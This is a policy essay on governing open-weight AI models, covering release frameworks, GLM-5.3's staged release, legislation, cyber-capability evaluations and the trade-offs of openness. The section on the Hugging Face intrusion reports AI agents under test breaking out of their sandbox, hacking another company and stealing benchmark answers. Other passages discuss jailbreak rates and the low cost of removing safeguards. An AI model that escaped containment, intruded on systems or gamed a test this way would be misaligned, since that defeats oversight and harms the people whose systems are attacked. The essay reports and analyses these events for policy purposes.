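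Anyone who wants to hold back dangerous models needs a way to recognise them. The framework that Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai published in November 2026 is the most detailed attempt to set release thresholds for open weights. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together.

| Dimension | What the developer assesses | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
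| Deployment environment | Where people will use the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, with no oversight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of user gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without its safeguards | Someone will bring out its full abilities with further training |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders can also adapt the model and run it themselves |

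The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year and not another. For example, society can absorb more of the danger from a model that is good at biology if every company that makes DNA to order must check what its customers order.

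The framework's triggers are stricter for open weights because a closed model's maker can rely on filters and bans. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 40% of attempts, and the company's filters stop 90% of the attempts. Criminals then succeed 4% of the time. To be equally safe, an open model without filters would have to be able to complete the task in only 4% of attempts.

Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one powerful computer, professional teams, and groups with resources like an AI company's. An ordinary user can't remove a large model's safeguards but can download a version from a team that has removed them, so the model's developer has to plan for the most capable group even when most users are harmless.

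The developer then places the model in one of three zones. It can publish a "green" model in full, provided the risk would stay acceptable if someone removed the safeguards. It should release a "yellow" model gradually or with restrictions, and suspend the release of a "red" one. If the developer discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, it cannot recall the model and can only rely on hosting sites and other organisations to limit the damage.

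Tse and colleagues also base testing requirements on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. A model much less capable than the best closed models needs only simple checks, while one that exceeds them needs the most testing and an outside audit. This is sensible, since withholding a model protects nobody if people can freely download an equally dangerous one.

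Assessing only marginal risk can also hide a cumulative increase in danger. Suppose each new model is 5% more dangerous than the last, and developers always compare a model with the one before it. No single release looks alarming, but after ten the danger has grown by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and tell developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

The framework has no rule for weighing the four dimensions against each other. Instead, the developer makes a "holistic judgment". Z.ai helped write the framework, sells the models it would cover, and appears in the document as an example of good practice. A regulator could use the same four dimensions, but the published framework is a form of company control.

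### GLM-5.3 and staged release

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, is an example of a staged release, in which the developer gives access first to a few vetted users and later to more. Z.ai held back the weights because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, other users got access later, and Z.ai planned to release the weights in about two weeks.

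Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI could not recall an earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner saw this as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. Concordia AI wrote the release framework with Z.ai, so his praise is informed but not independent.

The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a post on a technology company's blog. The delay had lasted 11 days. By 2 September people had downloaded the model 94,403 times and a smaller version 441,348 times.

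Defenders could use those days to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported Z.ai's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But over half of the servers exposed to Heartbleed were still exposed a month after the fix was released. Eleven days is probably long enough for some maintainers to write fixes but too short for many small operators to install them.

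A delay also protects people only if a bad test result can stop the release. Z.ai announced the release date before it had finished testing, and nobody outside the company could postpone it. The company may well have been ready to cancel, but outsiders had only its word for this.

Z.ai said it would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. It can enforce that on its own service, but it acknowledged that it cannot control how people modify or use the published weights. The licence also requires companies with revenue above $10 billion a year to pass a Z.ai security review before they sell access to the model. This could make a few giant hosting companies more careful, but it doesn't affect criminals, who ignore licences, and the smaller version has no such clause.

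American companies have staged the release of closed models too, partly under government pressure. According to Stratfor, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the federal government had vetted, and said this should not become the long-term default. OpenAI could have stopped at that stage or gone back to it, as Z.ai could until 25 August.

### Monitoring, repair and recall

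After release, a company that runs a closed model can ban accounts, repair the model for everyone at once and shut it down. The developer of an open model lacks these powers and has to rely on substitutes. Tse and colleagues suggest that the developer watch for abuse on its own paid service, since people who misuse downloaded copies may be trying similar things there. It can also examine modified versions that people upload and share warnings with other developers.

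Hosting companies could do more, because many people rent access to large open models instead of running the models themselves. A host can check who its customers are and watch for misuse.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Large hosting companies are a plausible chokepoint, though someone who runs a private copy would escape controls applied there.

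Researchers are also working on models that run only after an authorised decryption step. This might one day allow something like a recall, since the key holders could refuse to unlock the model. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has shown the method to work on the largest models. It would also give the key holders control of every copy, which would take away much of what people want from open weights.

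Recall has drawbacks even when it works. When Anthropic shut off its two models in June, customers who had done nothing wrong also lost access. A business built on a downloaded model could have kept using it.

### The law in Europe, the United States and China

The European Union has the clearest rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested them. Developers who publish their model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of this paperwork, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

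The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* compares with American proposals of 10²⁶. A commonly used estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the proposed American one.

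Developers of models above the threshold have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect its abilities or risks. A clinic that trains a model on its discharge letters would be unlikely to take on these duties. The European Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights are open, this could stop only the official downloads.

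The United States has no federal law that requires tests before release or limits the publication of weights. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency concluded that "current evidence is not sufficient" to justify restricting open weights (Fortune, 2024), but told officials to be ready to act if the risks grew.

On 3 June 2026, President Trump ordered a framework for testing models before release. Companies can volunteer closed models for government review under the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering including them later.

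The government has thus intervened more in closed models, which their makers can withdraw, than in open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. It would do the opposite if irreversibility were its main concern, but officials do not want to hold back American open models while Chinese ones spread. A voluntary scheme would not bind Chinese developers anyway.

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of several bills before Congress, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with large enough revenue and spending would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one.

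The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company therefore could not test a model behind its own filters and then rely on those results to publish the weights. The bill also adopts a version of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that is readily available elsewhere.

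Other proposals differ on how much power to give the federal government. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, while Jacobs and her colleagues want states to be free to adopt stronger ones. According to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026), a separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Any law requiring a licence to publish weights might also face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building in First Amendment protections regardless.

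China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not what someone abroad does with a downloaded model. In guidance on open models, the national standards committee TC260 asks developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and name prohibited uses. Z.ai presented the delay of GLM-5.3 as its own decision.

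### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. People on both sides of the argument about central control have cited the break-in.

It began, according to OpenAI (2026), while the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. It relied instead on isolating the models, which had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server.

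The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server. They used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and tried to get them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents used a malicious dataset to run their own code on a machine that processes uploads. From there they collected passwords and other credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, and OpenAI later confirmed that they had taken test solutions from the production database. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models. In a later analysis, it counted 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, as Mitchell reported.

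Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the break-in. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They then needed to reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack code. So the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own computers. It helped them finish the job in hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

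Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it when it published its account on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research prototype, reported the flaws it had found to the software's maker, and brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour. It also added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models for security work.

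The case is good evidence against applying one rule to everyone. An investigator and an attacker can send the same code, so a filter that checks only the code will treat them alike. The attacking models had no such filter, so the safeguard hindered the victim rather than the attacker.

But it is not evidence that closed models should have no safeguards, and Hugging Face says so. A provider can keep strict rules for the public and looser ones for people whose identity and purpose it has checked, without publishing its weights or its classifier. If Hugging Face had joined a trusted access programme in June, a closed model might have analysed the log.

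Defenders have to apply for vetted access before an attack, and the provider decides who qualifies. A volunteer-run forum may not think to apply, or may be turned down. Defenders also have to send sensitive logs to another company, which in this case might have been OpenAI, whose own models had carried out the attack. With an open-weight model, the victim can investigate without a provider's permission.

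That independence is expensive. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 on the same base as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights. At half a byte per weight, GLM-5.2 would need around 377 gigabytes of memory, more than 20 times as much as the processor that runs Shieldstral has. Hugging Face had the machines and the staff. Most small organisations would have to rent machines and hire staff during an emergency, or find a partner that already has both.

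The incident doesn't show that publishing powerful models makes people safer overall either. GLM-5.2 helped one defender analyse one attack, but attackers can download it too. In August, according to Axios, researchers found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

The record of central control by companies is mixed. OpenAI had complete control of its models and still failed to contain them, because it had turned off one safeguard and overestimated another. But once it understood what had happened, it could switch the prototype off, which nobody could have done if the model had been available for public download. The incident therefore supports outside scrutiny of what companies do with unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act would partly provide this, since its emergency orders could cover a company's internal use of a model as well as its release.

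### Who gains from central control

A company that says powerful models are too dangerous to publish may profit if nobody publishes them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules that penalise open models would favour closed ones. A few companies would then decide what AI may be used for, and their mistakes would affect everyone who depends on those companies.

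Anthropic attracts this suspicion most often, because it has released no open-weight models. In July 2026, Nvidia organised an industry letter against restrictions on open weights. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late and that Anthropic did not sign it at all. He accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to prohibit everything that makes open models useful.

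Supporters of open models also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models and develops such models itself. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress in December to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs among its reasons (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Commercial motives are a reason to check a company's claims carefully, but they don't show whether a particular model would help someone build a weapon.

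Supporters of regulation can also reply that they want to take power away from AI companies. Binding tests would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI first. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises Anthropic for circulating a draft bill that is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. If rules on closed models mainly protected their makers, Anthropic would have less reason to weaken them.

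This reply works better for large fixed duties on the biggest companies than for rules that cover everyone. An annual audit is a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI, but it might be more than a university could pay. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by exempting smaller developers from its heavier duties. This exemption is risky because a small developer could publish a very capable model, especially as training becomes cheaper.

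States can misuse central control too. The Trump administration decided not to publish its testing framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. Companies that don't know the rules can't show they have followed them, and the public can't tell whether officials are protecting safety or rewarding friends.

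Procedural rules can limit this risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to give written reasons for an emergency order, state what the company must do to end it, and defend it at a hearing if the company objected. Courts could review the order, and it would expire unless the Secretary made a new finding. The June order against Anthropic shows why such limits matter, since one letter led to the withdrawal of two models.

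If the United States restricted its own open models, it could also give up a market without reducing the danger, because users might turn to Chinese models, over which American regulators have less influence. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Instead of restrictions, Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. This could give people a better alternative, but someone who wants a model without safeguards would have no reason to choose the safer one.

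### Dual Governance and other combined designs

Central and community control can cover different decisions. The case for central control is strong when a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could help kill many people, but weak for a forum's rules on insults. A state could therefore decide which models are too dangerous to publish and set a few minimum rules, and communities could write and run everything above that minimum.

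Dual Governance combines central oversight with community work by having regulators certify and register safeguards that communities build. Avijit Ghosh and Dhanya Lakshmi proposed it for the United States in 2023, and argued that regulation alone is often unclear, differs between jurisdictions and can hold back innovation. Safety tools built by volunteers lack adequate oversight, and nobody can require their use.

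The community would notice harms and build tools faster than an agency could, and the agency would give the good tools official standing. A register could also help share the benefits of trusted access more widely. If a public body had already checked a volunteer security team, AI companies could accept its decision, and the team would not need to persuade each company separately.

However, the design does little about dangerous open weights, because registering a filter doesn't make anyone run it, and a criminal with a private copy will leave it out. Regulators could require large hosting companies to use registered safeguards, which would protect people who rent access to a model. According to Axios, the US government has considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.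 Under such a rule, hosts would want a recognised way to prove that their safeguards were adequate.

No regulator appears to run anything like Dual Governance. The closest proposal is in the FRONTIER Act, which would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations. The largest developers would have to hire one to assess their safeguards continuously and give it access to unredacted records. The department would check that these organisations were independent of the AI industry, and it could revoke their licences.

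The bill would apply the idea of official approval to auditors, so a community that had built a good classifier could not submit it for review, and a helpline would gain no say in the rules. The bill also has not passed.

Some existing schemes have other parts of the Dual Governance design. ROOST's Model Community collects open classifiers and sample policies, but no regulator reviews them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a public register of outsiders' tests, but a listing is not a certificate. An agency could first try Dual Governance on one narrow category, such as classifiers that detect grooming, where small services already have legal duties and few can test a tool themselves.

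## Measuring what openness costs and what it gains

Whether anyone should hold a model back depends on how much harm its release would add. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to work this out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They call the added harm marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Both figures have to allow for the other tools people can use and the defences already in place. A model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if criminals can get equally good emails from a free chatbot, or if spam filters catch them. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the research was not yet good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

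The same subtraction applies to a published safeguard. Releasing a filter adds risk if attackers learn to defeat it sooner than they would have by probing the service that uses it. But evaluators have mostly studied published models, and their results are of little use for estimating the risk of publishing a filter such as Llama Guard.

### How much a delay is worth

Suppose a new model can exploit a common kind of software flaw, and defenders patch their systems steadily enough that exposure halves every three months. If the developer waits *t* months before releasing the weights, the share of the harm that remains is 0.5^(t/3). After five months, this is about 31%.

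Now suppose a rival will publish an equally capable model after two months, whatever the first developer does.

| When the developer releases the weights | Total harm with no rival | Total harm with a rival release after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100% | 100% |
| After two months | 63% | 63% |
| After five months | 31% | 63% |

When the rival's model is included, the marginal risk of an immediate release is 37% of the original harm, because the other 63% would have happened anyway. Waiting two months avoids that 37%. Waiting longer gains little, since attackers can use the rival's model instead.

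Two careful developers can both go wrong by counting only the harm that their own release would add. If each expects the other to publish, each calculates that its own release adds almost none, so both publish and together cause harm that neither counted.

The value of a delay also depends heavily on how fast people patch. If exposure halves only once a year, which may be more realistic for small operators, a five-month delay still leaves 75% of the harm. Z.ai's 11-day delay of GLM-5.3 would have prevented about 8% of the harm at the faster rate and 2% at the slower one. Defenders can't patch flaws they don't know about, so a delay helps most when they can use the new model, or one as strong, during it.

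### How far open models trail closed ones

The time between the release of a closed model and an equally capable open one is how long defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated this gap for hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need over ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

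The second test was an attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier.

UK AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave the network result less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall by losing track of a long plan rather than lacking a hacking skill. The institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap is probably slightly smaller.

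In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark read the larger gap on the network test as a sign that open models can look strong but generalise less well. That is possible, but his reading relies on the part of the evidence that UK AISI trusts least.

The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek, so an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run. Extra runs help little if the model always stalls at the same step, though, and DeepSeek didn't get as far as GLM-5.2. Low prices also help defenders check large amounts of code.

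CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, independently reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, and that its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers.

Its results also give a reason to be wary of public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%, a gap of 12 points. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 42% and 61%, a gap of 19 points. Some of the public problems may have been in GLM-5.2's training data, but the tests also measure different skills, since PortBench involves rewriting a program in another programming language.

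### Kimi K3 and the size of the gap

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw and gets credit for partial progress.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scores K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

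On "The Last Ones", K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The simulated network had no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this shows only that K3 can attack a small, badly protected company.

The testers switched off the closed models' external filters to measure their full ability. That is the right way to compare what the models can do, but measuring marginal risk requires comparing open models with closed models that have their filters on. A criminal who cannot get past Anthropic's filters gets much less from Claude than these scores suggest, so a weaker open model could still be more useful to them.

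The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters may explain K3's weak hacking scores. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Because the filters block advanced hacking requests, Moonshot could have copied much of Fable's general ability but little of its hacking skill. If so, a safeguard on a closed model also limited an open one. This explanation is a guess based on an accusation, and any such protection was short-lived, since Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Mythos 5 in UK AISI's later tests.

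### Later estimates of the lag

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, made the most recent estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open model, he counted the days between the first publicly available closed model with the same score on a general index and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December nobody had released a better open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on the same date.

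Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its estimate of how far open models lag is close to the others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of an average lag of about four months, and calculates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Who measured it | Open model | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
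| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| Mozilla | Trend across models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index, on release | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General index, on release | 175 days |

It's harder to say whether the gap is closing. UK AISI found that it narrowed in hacking, but Raschka's figures for general ability go up and down, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Raschka also notes that companies may have had stronger models in private before they released them, in which case all these figures understate the closed developers' lead.

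A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index but scored less than half as much as the leading American models on ExploitBench. On professional work, Claude Fable 5's lead over K3 was clear but not overwhelming. Mozilla reports a gap of 92 Elo points, which means a grader should prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time.

### GLM-5.3

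In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Four months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people.

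Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). The difference is 1.5 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 2.3 points even if every attempt were independent, so the test can't show which model is better. The percentages are much lower than CAISI's because Anthropic counted only complete attacks.

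In a second test, with 100 tasks based on open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. An Anthropic researcher also let GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is a single case, but it is closer to a real attack than either benchmark.

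Anthropic sells a rival product, so it matters that other testers agree about GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI also rated it the strongest open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

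GLM-5.3 did not stay ahead of other open models for long. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger hacking model by UK AISI's measure, 71 days later. If exposure halved every three months, as in the invented example, holding GLM-5.3 back until then would have prevented at most 42% of its harm, much more than an 11-day delay could. This estimate assumes that Moonshot would have released its model anyway.

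### What the models refuse to do

A model can be capable of an attack and still refuse to carry it out. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. But when CAISI had it build attacks step by step in ten ExploitBench tasks, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

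The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 attempted every offensive hacking and sensitive biology task set by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI's results suggest why its findings on GLM-5.2 differ from SaferAI's. The model seems to react more to openly stated bad intentions than to dangerous work, and an attacker can leave those intentions unstated.

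CAISI did find that none of 31 published attacks could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, for example through instructions hidden in an email. This strength protects the person using the model, but not the people that user might want to attack.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the techniques and knows its own defences well, so an outside tester might have found a smaller difference. Closed models from other companies did worse than Claude. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

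None of these tests involved changing the weights. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, which a criminal group could easily afford. Refusal tests on an open model therefore show what a casual user can get from it, while the capability tests are a better guide to what a more determined user could get.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much harm a determined attacker could do with them. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues describe the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could. They trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests.

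They then compared these versions with models that were already available. Both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company considered below its threshold for high risk. In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored slightly higher than other open models on some tests but did not advance the frontier by much. OpenAI cited these results in its decision to publish the weights.

This test came close to measuring marginal risk, because OpenAI first removed the model's refusals and then compared it with its alternatives. However, OpenAI was testing its own model, and a better-funded or more inventive attacker might have got further. The finding is also out of date as a guide to open models in general, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can do things that no model could do in August 2025.

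The method is still good, and developers of stronger models have more reason to use it. CAISI didn't test any versions of GLM-5.2 with refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### How much harm anyone has observed

A model that is able and willing to help an attacker does not necessarily cause harm, and there is very little data on harm. By 6 October 2026, six weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to the blog of the hosting company Donweb, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, made this point in the newsletter Interconnects and argued that it weakens the case for a ban.

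The lack of attacks publicly traced to GLM-5.3 in its first six weeks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that no attacks happened. Six weeks is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. If criminals had carried out 20 serious attacks with GLM-5.3, and each had a 5% chance of being publicly traced to it by then, the chance that none would have been traced is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

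Misuse of closed models is easier to see than misuse of open ones, because a company like Anthropic can find attackers in its own logs and publish what they did. A simple count of known incidents would therefore overstate misuse of closed models relative to open ones.

Even when investigators know that an attacker used an open model, as in the August attack on Taiwan's government, they have to work out what the attacker could have done without it. The link to open models is clearer for AI-generated child abuse images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says that harms from AI-generated content, such as fraud and intimate images made without consent, are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

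Better records of attacks that used AI models would help more than another benchmark. Police and security firms could record which model an attacker used, how they identified it, and whether a closed model had refused the same request. Over a year or two, these records might show whether open models let people commit crimes they could not otherwise have committed.

### What openness gains

The benefits need the same subtraction. A benefit of open weights counts only if people could not have got it from a closed model.

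Safety research passes this test most clearly. Without access to weights, O'Brien and colleagues could not have studied filtered training data, and Hossain and colleagues could not have studied tampering. UK AISI says that some of its Model Transparency team's work also needs weights. Closed companies give some researchers special access, but Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall for *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that academics who study attacks find this access much harder to get than those who study defence. Nobody has measured how much safer this research has made models.

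Open models differ technically from closed ones in that people can run them locally and privately. UK AISI notes that a hospital running a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model. It is less clear how many people choose open models for this reason. In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach finished products. Security, privacy or compliance was a difficulty for 26% of respondents, so running a model privately evidently doesn't remove those problems.

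Open models are popular. In August 2026, they made up eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers. This traffic goes to companies that host the models, so it is better evidence of low prices and choice than of private use.

There are good examples of openness helping neglected languages and small communities, but few measurements. Mozilla mentions the Māori broadcaster, farmers in East Africa who can diagnose diseased cassava leaves on their phones without a signal, and a public Swiss group that released its model's weights, data and code. It gives no figures for how accurate these systems are or how much they have helped. The Māori broadcaster trained its model on its own recordings, so its success owes little to any company's decision to publish a powerful model.

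The cassava model, which fits on a phone and recognises leaf diseases, poses no danger to people in other countries. Much of what communities want from open AI may come from small models like this, so they might lose little if governments restricted the release of only the most dangerous models.

Defence is different because the useful model is often also the dangerous one. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found flaws in 269 software projects, and that some of the flaws were about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios describes them as "critical or high". Both accounts use Z.ai's own figures, which count the flaws found, not those fixed.

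They also don't show what openness added. Anthropic never published the weights of Mythos Preview, yet it says the trusted defenders who received the model found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The extra benefit of an open model goes to people whom a closed company would have given access too late or not at all. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made this argument, saying advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams.

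Some evidence suggests that open models are good enough for security work. In tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding bugs, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in after closed models had refused.

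| Gain | Evidence so far | What nobody has measured well |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Published experiments that needed the weights | How much safer models became |
| Lower cost | Price per task in UK AISI's tests | Whether attackers or defenders save more |
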